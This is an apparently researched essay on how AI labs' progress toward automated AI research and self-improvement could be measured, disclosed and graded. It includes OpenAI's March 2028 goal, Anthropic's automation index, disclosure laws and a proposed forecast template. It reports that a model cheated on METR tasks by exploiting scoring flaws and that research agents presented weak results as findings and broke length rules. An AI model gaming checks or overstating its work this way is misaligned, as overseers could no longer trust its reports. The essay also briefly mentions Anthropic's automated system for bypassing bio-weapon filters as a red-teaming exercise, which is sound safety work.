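As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not published the definition of an automated researcher that Altman promised in 2025, or at least not one that specifies a success rate, a project length or an outside judge. OpenAI has a reason beyond convenience for keeping people in the description. It says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI, in which AI does the research that produces its successors). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, remarked that RSI looked like OpenAI's "new AGI". If he is right, one term that nobody could define precisely may be replaced by another.

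A test of who has the ideas would separate a researcher from an intern better than a test of working time. OpenAI's November update contains a rough test of this kind. Its staff credited people with all the central ideas they identified in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some staff working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said his own idea had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

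### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic grades its progress towards automated research with a running measure, the R&D Automation Index, instead of a single date. The index, described in a September 2026 Anthropic post on the pace of AI development, gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". This means work that reaches the fourth level of Anthropic's automation scale, where Claude carries out the work and people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

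Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Those models may have been too lenient, but constant leniency cannot explain the rise in the score. In February people led nearly all the work, so if the rating model had wrongly credited Claude with leading even 5% of that work, the score would have been about 5%. It was under 1%. For error alone to have raised the score to 26%, the rating model would have had to become more lenient, or much more of the work would have had to be so close to Claude-led that a small misjudgement could change its rating. Either is possible, and outsiders would need a sample of the rated work to find out.

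METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. According to their report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, staff told them that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work under supervision, but it suggests that "leads" somewhat overstates Claude's role.

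According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index and found Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The two published figures give a similar answer, since the share rose by about 25 points in six months and at that rate would reach 100% in early 2028. But two points are weak evidence for a trend, and Greenblatt's argument that the last skills will be the hardest to automate applies fully here.

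### An outside test that the agents failed

OpenAI and Anthropic measured their agents on work that their own staff had chosen to hand over. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose the work themselves. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, money for computing and full access to the web to write a paper good enough for such a conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

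The agents did all the engineering without help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial plans closely resembled the human researchers'. They then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Within ten hours both had dropped their most ambitious aims, and neither changed course much afterwards. They finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent, and they broke explicit rules on paper length. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software and saw nearly all of the same failures.

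There were only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But ordinary blind review has worse problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a company can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. The scores here were also so low that a biased grader probably didn't change the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues released the logs and the paper for the one question that has since become public, so others can check.

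The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. This is relevant to Anthropic's index because it shows that AI graders are not always lenient toward AI work, at least when they have a demanding standard to apply.

The result does not contradict OpenAI's claim, because an intern does well-defined tasks and these agents failed at the parts nobody had defined, such as choosing a convincing experiment or abandoning a bad one. The result is much stronger evidence about the March 2028 researcher, whose job would consist largely of those parts. Both models are now several releases old, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

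### Outside graders have choices too

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can always solve. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, produced both scores. They differed because the tests used different *harnesses*, the software that shows a model the problem, keeps track of what it has done and passes on its moves.

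The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher one came from a harness that let the model use features OpenAI had designed for managing its working memory. ARC Prize uses 62.7% when it compares companies, while OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark.

Each side has a reasonable case. A standard harness may hold a model back if its maker trained it to work with particular tools, and customers will be using those tools. But if each company brings its own software, the test compares combinations of model and software, and some of the skill may come from code that people wrote. A forecaster who had said that AI would pass 90% by the end of 2026 would be right or wrong depending on whether the score came from a standard harness or the company's own software, which almost no forecast specifies.

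When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had to decide how to count tasks on which the model had cheated. It published three time horizons, each counting the cheating differently, and warned that the figures were not robust.

In a hypothetical test, a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 45 legitimately, passes 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fails 35. Its score is 45% or 65%, depending on whether the judge counts the 20 exploited passes.

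| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45 / 100 = 45% |
| Leave them out | 45 / 80 = 56% |
| Count them as successes | 65 / 100 = 65% |

If these tasks were all the same length, the model's 50% time horizon would be shorter than that length under the strictest rule and longer under the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, because the work was not done. But it may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly if the flaw had not been there. Leaving those runs out may also bias the result, because it removes the tasks where cheating was easiest, and they may differ from the rest.

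The Forecasting Research Institute cannot easily measure whether AI progress by 2030 is "slow", "moderate" or "rapid", so it plans to ask its expert panel in December 2030 which scenario comes closest to reality. In 2025, it asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first mistakenly reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

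A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid", and that most will pick something else, would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario almost no chance of winning. An expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will pick "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to, could give the same answer. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected its wording. The panel's 23%, which is compared with Amodei's forecast for 2026 or 2027, is therefore an expected vote share and is weak evidence of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. The panel's AGI forecast avoids this problem because that question asked for the chance that most panelists would agree.

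### The panel that was to verify AGI

For a time, OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the claim, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, so it made sense to have a neutral judge.

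The companies revised the agreement in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress its technology makes. This removed the main financial reason for calling on the panel. OpenAI has not declared AGI, and neither company appears to have named any panel members. The companies also did not publish a test for the panel to apply, so it would first have had to decide on one.

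### Four ways to settle a claim

| Method | Who chooses the test | Who sees the evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The laboratory | The laboratory | It settles on a definition after seeing the results |
| Named benchmark | The benchmark's makers | Anyone who can run the model | The score depends on the harness, or the problems leak |
| Outside evaluator with access | The evaluator, within limits the laboratory sets | The evaluator | The laboratory withholds or redacts evidence |
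| Expert vote | Whoever writes the question | The experts, mostly from public sources | Experts vote on systems they have never used |

Labs can assess themselves quickly, and for some questions no one else has the data. Anthropic rightly argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development, but a company need not judge that evidence itself.

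Benchmarks are best for narrow claims. If OpenAI had named a benchmark in October 2025, with a harness and a pass mark, nobody would have needed to argue in September about whether it had reached its intern milestone. But a benchmark measures only what its makers could score automatically, and Kirgis and colleagues found that agents do badly on the parts of research that are hardest to score that way.

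According to Mowshowitz, METR had access to Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews, and used them to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. The estimate would have been lower without the unreleased models, so anyone relying on public releases would have missed part of the acceleration.

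In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report, which was originally about 100 pages long. The public version therefore lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still say that it had seen more evidence than was published and whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers have to trust METR on this, although that is easier than trusting a company with a product to sell. The arrangement also didn't settle who decides whether a milestone has been reached. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's position was that no current model had been shown to cross it. Because the policy is Anthropic's own, its interpretation prevails, except where new laws impose duties to allow audits.

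Of these methods, only an expert vote can handle a threshold as broad as AGI, because people can weigh hundreds of abilities that no single test covers. But voting is slow, and the experts can judge only what they have seen. The panel's definition of AGI also requires that the system be on sale. If OpenAI built its automated researcher in March 2028 and kept it for internal use, the company could announce the milestone that day, and an evaluator with access could confirm it within months. The panel, which would never have used the system, could keep voting no for years.

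## What do laboratories disclose today, and what must they disclose?

Outsiders can judge an unreleased AI system only from what its maker publishes or reports to a government. AI companies publish a lot about what their current models can do and much less about what they expect to build next. Most laws on advanced AI also require much less disclosure about future models than about current ones. The exception is the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies that sign it to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. The companies must give these estimates to a regulator but need not publish them.

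### What the public gets

System cards are the most regular disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major model and state in it whether they think the model has crossed a safety threshold. Readers can compare cards to see how fast abilities have improved, but a card normally gives no expected date for crossing the next threshold.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which it introduced in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. According to AiNews, the reports come out every three to six months and cover capabilities, threats and protections, and outside experts must review them under certain conditions. The version of the policy in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate sections on redactions, the choice of reviewers and the access they get. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling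 Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument for releasing a model and decides for itself which arguments are good.

OpenAI's September 2026 post on research acceleration is unusual because it describes the company's own work rather than a particular model. Fortune (2026) called it "unusually granular". It includes measurements, a short account of the methods, a goal with a target date and an open problem.

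OpenAI also published data that outsiders almost never see on how safety restrictions changed its use of chips. After it tightened the rules for its Astra model on 7 August, the chips allocated to reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers shifted to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. That figure is useful for forecasting the effect of a pause, because it shows that restricting one model may slow a company's research much less than it slows work on that model.

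OpenAI said it would keep publishing such information even if no law required it, and it published an update in November. But it can change its measures at any time, so it could drop one whose results stopped looking good.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish less about how AI is changing their own research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists all three among twelve companies that have published a safety policy. These policies name dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them, but they generally don't include a forecast of when that will happen. Google DeepMind came closer to a forecast in a 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where its researchers called powerful AI by 2030 plausible but stressed that they were highly uncertain.

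### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety projects with target dates. It hopes that public dates will push its departments to work together and that other developers will publish their own goals. It redacts parts of the public version, but its full-time employees and board can read the whole roadmap. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive called *Previous goals*, so readers can compare what the company promised with what it later reported. No other leading laboratory appears to keep a similar record.

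| Goal | First due date | Stated confidence | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | High | Done on 29 March |
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Recorded as done on 2 April |
| Plan a research environment cut off from outside networks | 15 May 2026 | Not stated | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
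| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Not stated | Recorded as done on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Not stated | Done |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Partly done, then retired |
| Find flaws in safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done on 6 October |

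Anthropic completed five of the seven goals early or within about a week of the first date. It finished both of the goals it was highly confident about. It was less sure of two others, and it finished one almost three months early and left the other partly done. This pattern is consistent with good calibration, but four cases are too few to distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from a poor one.

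The goals also differ a lot in difficulty. A company can nearly always write an internal report by a deadline if it wants to. The goal on finding flaws was a research problem, and Anthropic described its test in February, before it had a result. Anthropic built an automated system to get past the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, and compared it with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to do the same. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

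The isolated research environment was late because Anthropic moved staff and resources to other security work in May, and it explained why. Planning took 181 days instead of 43 (a pace ratio of 24%), but because of that move, the delay is weak evidence of how well Anthropic had estimated the work. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not focused on physical security, which was part of the original plan.

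Anthropic's weakest result was on its goal for Claude's constitution, the document describing the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. It had planned regular checks on a sample of its training data, and thorough tests of its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. It stopped running the checks routinely because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and it did fewer of the tests than it had intended. In July it had already changed the deadline for updating the public constitution from 90 days after an internal update to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on that update. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it gives the company more time.

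Five goals are still open. The earliest, a policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, is due on 15 December 2026. Anthropic can hardly miss the one due on 15 January 2027, because it promises either to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or to explain why it decided not to.

Nearly all of these dates concern safety work. On capabilities, Anthropic says only that its systems could plausibly, "as soon as early 2027", fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. It gives no probability. According to a note from May 2026, powerful AI may arrive within one to two years, which means between May 2027 and May 2028. Amodei's June essay implied a similar range.

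Anthropic expects to have met most of its safety goals by the time its systems can automate research. But its largest security goal, a broad effort to stop attackers from stealing or tampering with its models, is due on 1 July 2027. If research automation arrives at the early end of Anthropic's forecast range, that work could still be several months from completion.

### What regulators get

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

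The safety chapter comes closest to requiring an AI forecast. Signatories must define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their models have not reached. They must then estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

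But these estimates concern dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, not the arrival of AGI, and each company defines its own tiers. Companies submit the estimates in a document to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, while the public may get only a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary for the EU and its framework under Californian law.

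Signatories must review these documents regularly, so the AI Office should gradually accumulate dated estimates from each company that it can compare with what happened. This could become the best record of laboratory forecasts, but outsiders could not score the estimates unless the AI Office or the companies published them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require AI developers to forecast research milestones. Large developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Officials can learn from these summaries about a powerful system that its developer has not released, but not when the company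 expects to reach its next milestone.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly called a danger remote while its staff expected it within months could therefore be breaking the law. No court appears to have ruled on this.

New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to disclose present risks and protections, but not forecasts. The best guide to Illinois' SB 315 is OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which groups it with the California and New York laws as sharing common requirements. The requirements OpenAI would build on these include risk evaluations, transparency reports, audits and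 incident reports, but no predicted dates.

| Rules | Forecast required? | Report of present capability or risk required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign | Yes, for the next risk tier | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Apparently not | Yes, going by OpenAI's account |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | No legal duty |

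President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

Even when companies must publish something, readers need a way to check that it is accurate. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares disclosure without verification to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors, where it could report any income it liked. Investors trust real accounts mainly because independent auditors check them, but nobody had an equivalent way to check whether AI companies followed their own safety plans. Forecasts are easier to check than safety plans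 because outsiders can wait until the forecast date and see whether the milestone was reached, unless only the company can observe it.

### What investors get

US securities law calls a prediction about a company's future, such as expected revenue or a product launch, a *forward-looking statement*. Investors who lose money when a prediction fails may sue, claiming that the company misled them. In 1995 Congress created a *safe harbour*, a set of conditions under which companies are protected, so that fear of lawsuits would not keep them quiet.

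A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. A general remark that the future is uncertain is not enough. The company is also protected if investors cannot prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false.

The 1995 law's safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, or companies that do not yet report regularly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. If an IPO's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone intended to mislead them.

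In its 2015 Omnicare decision, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that wrote "we believe powerful AI will arrive in 2027" in a registration statement could therefore be liable if it did not disclose that most of its own researchers had told it otherwise.

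A company preparing an IPO thus has strong reasons to warn of what could happen but little reason to name a date. The law also limits publicity before an offering. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft and had not yet set the price or number of shares, but disclosed little else.

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, warned investors that models could pass their flaws on to the successors they help build, and that these flaws might be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. Boston 25 News quotes another warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. On that reading, investors have good reason to want to know when Anthropic expects to achieve it,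 but published accounts of the prospectus quote no date for that or for powerful AI.

Investors who dislike the disclosures can do little except sell their shares. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so public shareholders cannot outvote them.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus and has put off its listing until 2027. It sent the SEC a confidential draft in June and said that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026).

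Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The safe harbour can cover statements it makes as a public company, so it can now publish a dated forecast with proper warnings at much less legal risk than in the prospectus. It still has no general duty to publish one, but SEC rules require public companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a major effect on their finances. If Anthropic's managers knew that automated research would soon transform its costs, they would probably have to discuss it, though perhaps without a date.

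### OpenAI's call for mandatory tracking

In its September post, OpenAI wrote that "we and other companies should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI". It had made a more detailed proposal in its June blueprint. Companies would publicly report how they track that progress, with redactions for security and trade secrets. They would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and independent assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block their release. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

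Three days after the September post, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, repeated the call for shared measures in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wrote that Congress should pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned.

OpenAI's proposal would require companies to report their progress so far. They could comply by publishing the kind of figures OpenAI already does, without giving a date or probability for any future milestone. The proposal would also replace state laws on the same risks with a single federal law, which companies have an obvious reason to prefer. Mandatory reports would still help outsiders make better forecasts if companies all measured progress in the same way.

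Laboratories don't yet disclose comparable measures of their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI says in its own blueprint that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the blueprint for presenting a sequence "with unstated prerequisites" as a list of obligations. For example, comparable reports can't be produced until measurements are agreed.

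Legislators have mostly proposed other measures. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, is the closest to OpenAI's proposal. It would require independent organisations licensed by the government to audit and assess AI developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could also suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The article does not mention a duty to publish progress towards recursive self-improvement.

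Some members of Congress want to stop the research that OpenAI wants companies to track. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, the bill would also place independent auditors inside every leading laboratory, and they would report to a new federal agency. Those auditors could learn much more than OpenAI's public reports would reveal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced development, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave their proposal little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

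Republican leaders showed little interest in new duties. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, and Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Pressure for a law has continued. In November the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called for a special committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

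### Who discloses what

The table covers what companies publish in their own documents. It leaves out remarks in interviews, such as the probability Amodei gave in March 2025 and Zuckerberg's admission about AI agents.

| Laboratory | Present capability | Open problems | Dated goals | Probabilities | Past misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | System cards and research-acceleration posts | Yes, including how to reach full RSI safely | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None given for the goal | No regular record |
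| Anthropic | System cards, Risk Reports and the R&D Automation Index | Some, in its roadmap and prospectus | Safety goals up to July 2027 | In words only, such as "moderate confidence" | Archive of changed and completed safety goals |
| Google DeepMind | Model cards and safety evaluations | Yes, in its 2025 paper on AGI safety | None known | None known | None known |
| Meta | Model documentation and a safety policy | Few | None known | None known | None known |
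| xAI | Model cards and a safety policy | Few | None known | None known | None known |

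## What should a disclosure of progress, open problems and dated goals contain?

No leading laboratory publishes a capability goal with a deadline, a probability, a test of success and a record of earlier misses in one place. Nobody appears to have written a complete template for such a disclosure, though people have proposed most of its parts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked Anthropic for more precise and testable predictions, including intermediate ones before the final date. Sarma and colleagues called for forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy.

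Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about the California AI safety bill SB 1047, proposed four transparency measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). A laboratory would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, and its *safety case*, the argument for why its models will not cause a catastrophe. Employees who reported violations of the law or extreme risks would have legal protection. None of these measures requires a forecast, so they help a laboratory describe its present work and open problems but not set dated goals.

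### Ten things to state

| What to state | Who has asked for it or already does it |
|---|---|
| The milestone, and the rule for deciding whether the laboratory has reached it | Greenblatt; Sarma and colleagues |
| A probability or range of dates, separate from the goal | Greenblatt, who had to guess Anthropic's probability |
| The conditions the date assumes | Sarma and colleagues, for forecasts in general |
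| Present measurements, with the method and known failures | OpenAI does much of this |
| Open problems, what would count as solving each, and whether the date assumes a solution | Nobody in this form; Ball and Kokotajlo's safety cases come closest |
| Checkpoints within 6 to 24 months | Greenblatt; Sarma and colleagues |
| A named outside grader | Sarma and colleagues; OpenAI, in its June blueprint |
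| A log of past forecasts and revisions | Greenblatt; Anthropic keeps one for safety goals |
| The spread of staff opinion | Nobody directly, though Greenblatt noticed the gap at Anthropic |
| What the laboratory is withholding, and why | Ball and Kokotajlo; METR, in its study of Anthropic |

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review whose publishers grade their own predictions, illustrates why a disclosure has to state in advance how its goals will be graded. The publishers scored two of ten forecasts from 2025 as hits, three as misses and five as partial, so the hit rate was anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how a reader counts the partial ones. They admit that grading takes judgement, and they publish a justification for every verdict so that readers can disagree.

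If a laboratory publishes a probability beside its goal, outsiders can score the forecast while staff keep their target. Several dates, each with its own probability, are better still. For example, a laboratory might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2034. Readers can then see how late it might be, and after enough such forecasts they can check whether about 80% of the milestones arrived between the first and last dates.

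The conditions can change a forecast a lot. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to show how a date would move under different levels of investment, for instance, because a bare probability doesn't tell policymakers what their decisions would change. For a laboratory's own goal, the main conditions are funding, computing power and safety approval. Suppose the laboratory gives the milestone a 70% chance if all three hold and 10% otherwise, and thinks there is a 60% chance that all three will hold. The overall probability is

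0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%

Publishing only the 70% conditional forecast would make the milestone look likely when the laboratory thinks it slightly unlikely. The laboratory also has to list the conditions in advance, because a company that misses a date can always find something that didn't go as it assumed.

OpenAI's September post on research acceleration is a good example of how to report present measurements. OpenAI explained how it judged success, left out groups with fewer than 50 sessions or users, and warned that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues would add the number and length of the experiments that agents run, their error rates, and the kinds of research problem that people hand over to them. A disclosure should also include cost, because a success rate means less without the cost of each success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace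 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of coding agents a day. The method has to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat because, according to Sarma and colleagues, outside evaluations often give much lower scores than developers report for the same models.

Open problems are the item that laboratories most often fail to connect to their dates. Zach Stein-Perlman, who independently assesses laboratories' safety work, pointed out that Anthropic had no plan to have the security AGI would require in place by 2026, the date Amodei was predicting for AGI (Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*). Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic expected to solve the problem in time, expected to build AGI without solving it, or did not plan around its own date. A disclosure should therefore say, for each open problem, what evidence would count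 as a solution and whether the date depends on having one.

Checkpoints should come early enough to test a forecast before its final date. Greenblatt suggested that, ideally, the laboratory would expect them to be reached and its critics would not. Suppose the laboratory gives a checkpoint an 80% chance and the critics give it 75%. If it is reached, the evidence favours the laboratory by only 0.80 / 0.75, or about 1.07 to 1. If the critics had said 20%, reaching it would favour the laboratory by 4 to 1, and missing it would favour the critics by the same ratio.

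The laboratory should name an outside grader before it has results, because afterwards it could pick a sympathetic one. The grader also needs access to the evidence and permission to publish an unfavourable verdict. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that metrics for recursive self-improvement and a system of certified assessors do not yet exist. That is a serious problem for a law but a smaller one for a single goal, because a laboratory can hire a competent grader without waiting for certification. METR has worked inside Anthropic, and researchers who wrote two NeurIPS papers graded agents' attempts at the same questions.

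The log helps readers decide how much weight to give the next forecast. Greenblatt said he would give more weight to people's views if they made intermediate predictions and acknowledged the ones that failed. Anthropic has proposed rules under which AI companies would keep every version of their safety frameworks for at least five years and name an officer responsible for complying with them. Similar rules would suit forecasts, although five years is too short for a forecast that looks ten years ahead. A log also needs a baseline against which to judge its hit rate. The State of AI Report graded 59 predictions it made between 2018 and 2024 and counted 31 hits, or 53%. A coin flip is the wrong comparison, according to the report, because most of the predictions concerned unlikely events, and predicting that nothing unusual would happen would have scored well.

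A laboratory could poll its staff anonymously about timelines and publish the median, the middle half of the answers and the number of replies. The results would show whether an official date is the company's view or its chief executive's. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

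Finally, a disclosure should list each kind of information the laboratory has withheld, why, and whether anyone outside the laboratory has seen it. METR did something similar when it stated whether its conclusions about Anthropic depended on evidence that readers could not see.

### OpenAI's March 2028 goal in this form

OpenAI has described its goal of an automated AI researcher several times since October 2025. The table puts the published facts into the form above, with some items split in two.

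| Item | What OpenAI has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | An automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment | Partly filled |
| Rule for deciding | No success rate, project length or set of test projects | Cannot be filled |
| Goal date | March 2028 | Filled |
| Probability or range | "Plausible" (October 2025) and "strong progress" (September 2026), but no number | Cannot be filled |
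| Safety conditions | OpenAI will slow or stop work that it cannot sufficiently safeguard | Partly filled |
| Funding and computing conditions | None stated for this goal | Cannot be filled |
| Present measurements | In October 2026, agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that take a person 2–4 hours and 35% of those that take 4–8 hours | Filled |
| Known failures | Agents failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for serving models | Filled |
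| Open problems | OpenAI does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely | Partly filled |
| What would solve them, and whether the date assumes it | Not stated | Cannot be filled |
| Checkpoints before March 2028 | None since the research intern, which OpenAI says it reached in September 2026 | Cannot be filled |
| Outside grader | None named | Cannot be filled |
| Log of forecasts and revisions | The intern goal and OpenAI's own verdict on it | Partly filled |
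| Staff opinion on the date | None | Cannot be filled |
| What OpenAI is withholding | A general statement that it protects security and proprietary information | Partly filled |

Three of the 15 rows are filled, five are partly filled and seven are blank. The filled rows give the date and the facts about the present. The blanks include the rule, the probability and the grader, so an outsider could not grade the goal in March 2028 even if they knew exactly what OpenAI had built.

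OpenAI could probably fill several blanks from documents it already has. Altman called the intern and researcher goals the "core thrust" of the research programme, according to Engadget, and Pachocki said that the company plans and organises its work around the dates, so it presumably has some idea of the computing power it will need. The safety condition is more important than its short entry suggests. In a policy post in September, OpenAI said that if it could not meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth, it should put safety first. It does not appear to have said how likely it is to face that choice before March 2028.

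A rule for deciding whether a system counts as an automated researcher is harder to write, but OpenAI has a starting point. It already sorts its agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. The rule could require a system to handle all six phases, as an automated researcher would need to.

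Here is an invented example, which OpenAI has not proposed. An outside grader chooses 20 research projects, each of which would take a skilled researcher about three months. By 31 March 2028, an OpenAI system must complete at least 10 of them to a standard the grader sets in advance. A person may supervise but may not choose the method or contribute the central idea.

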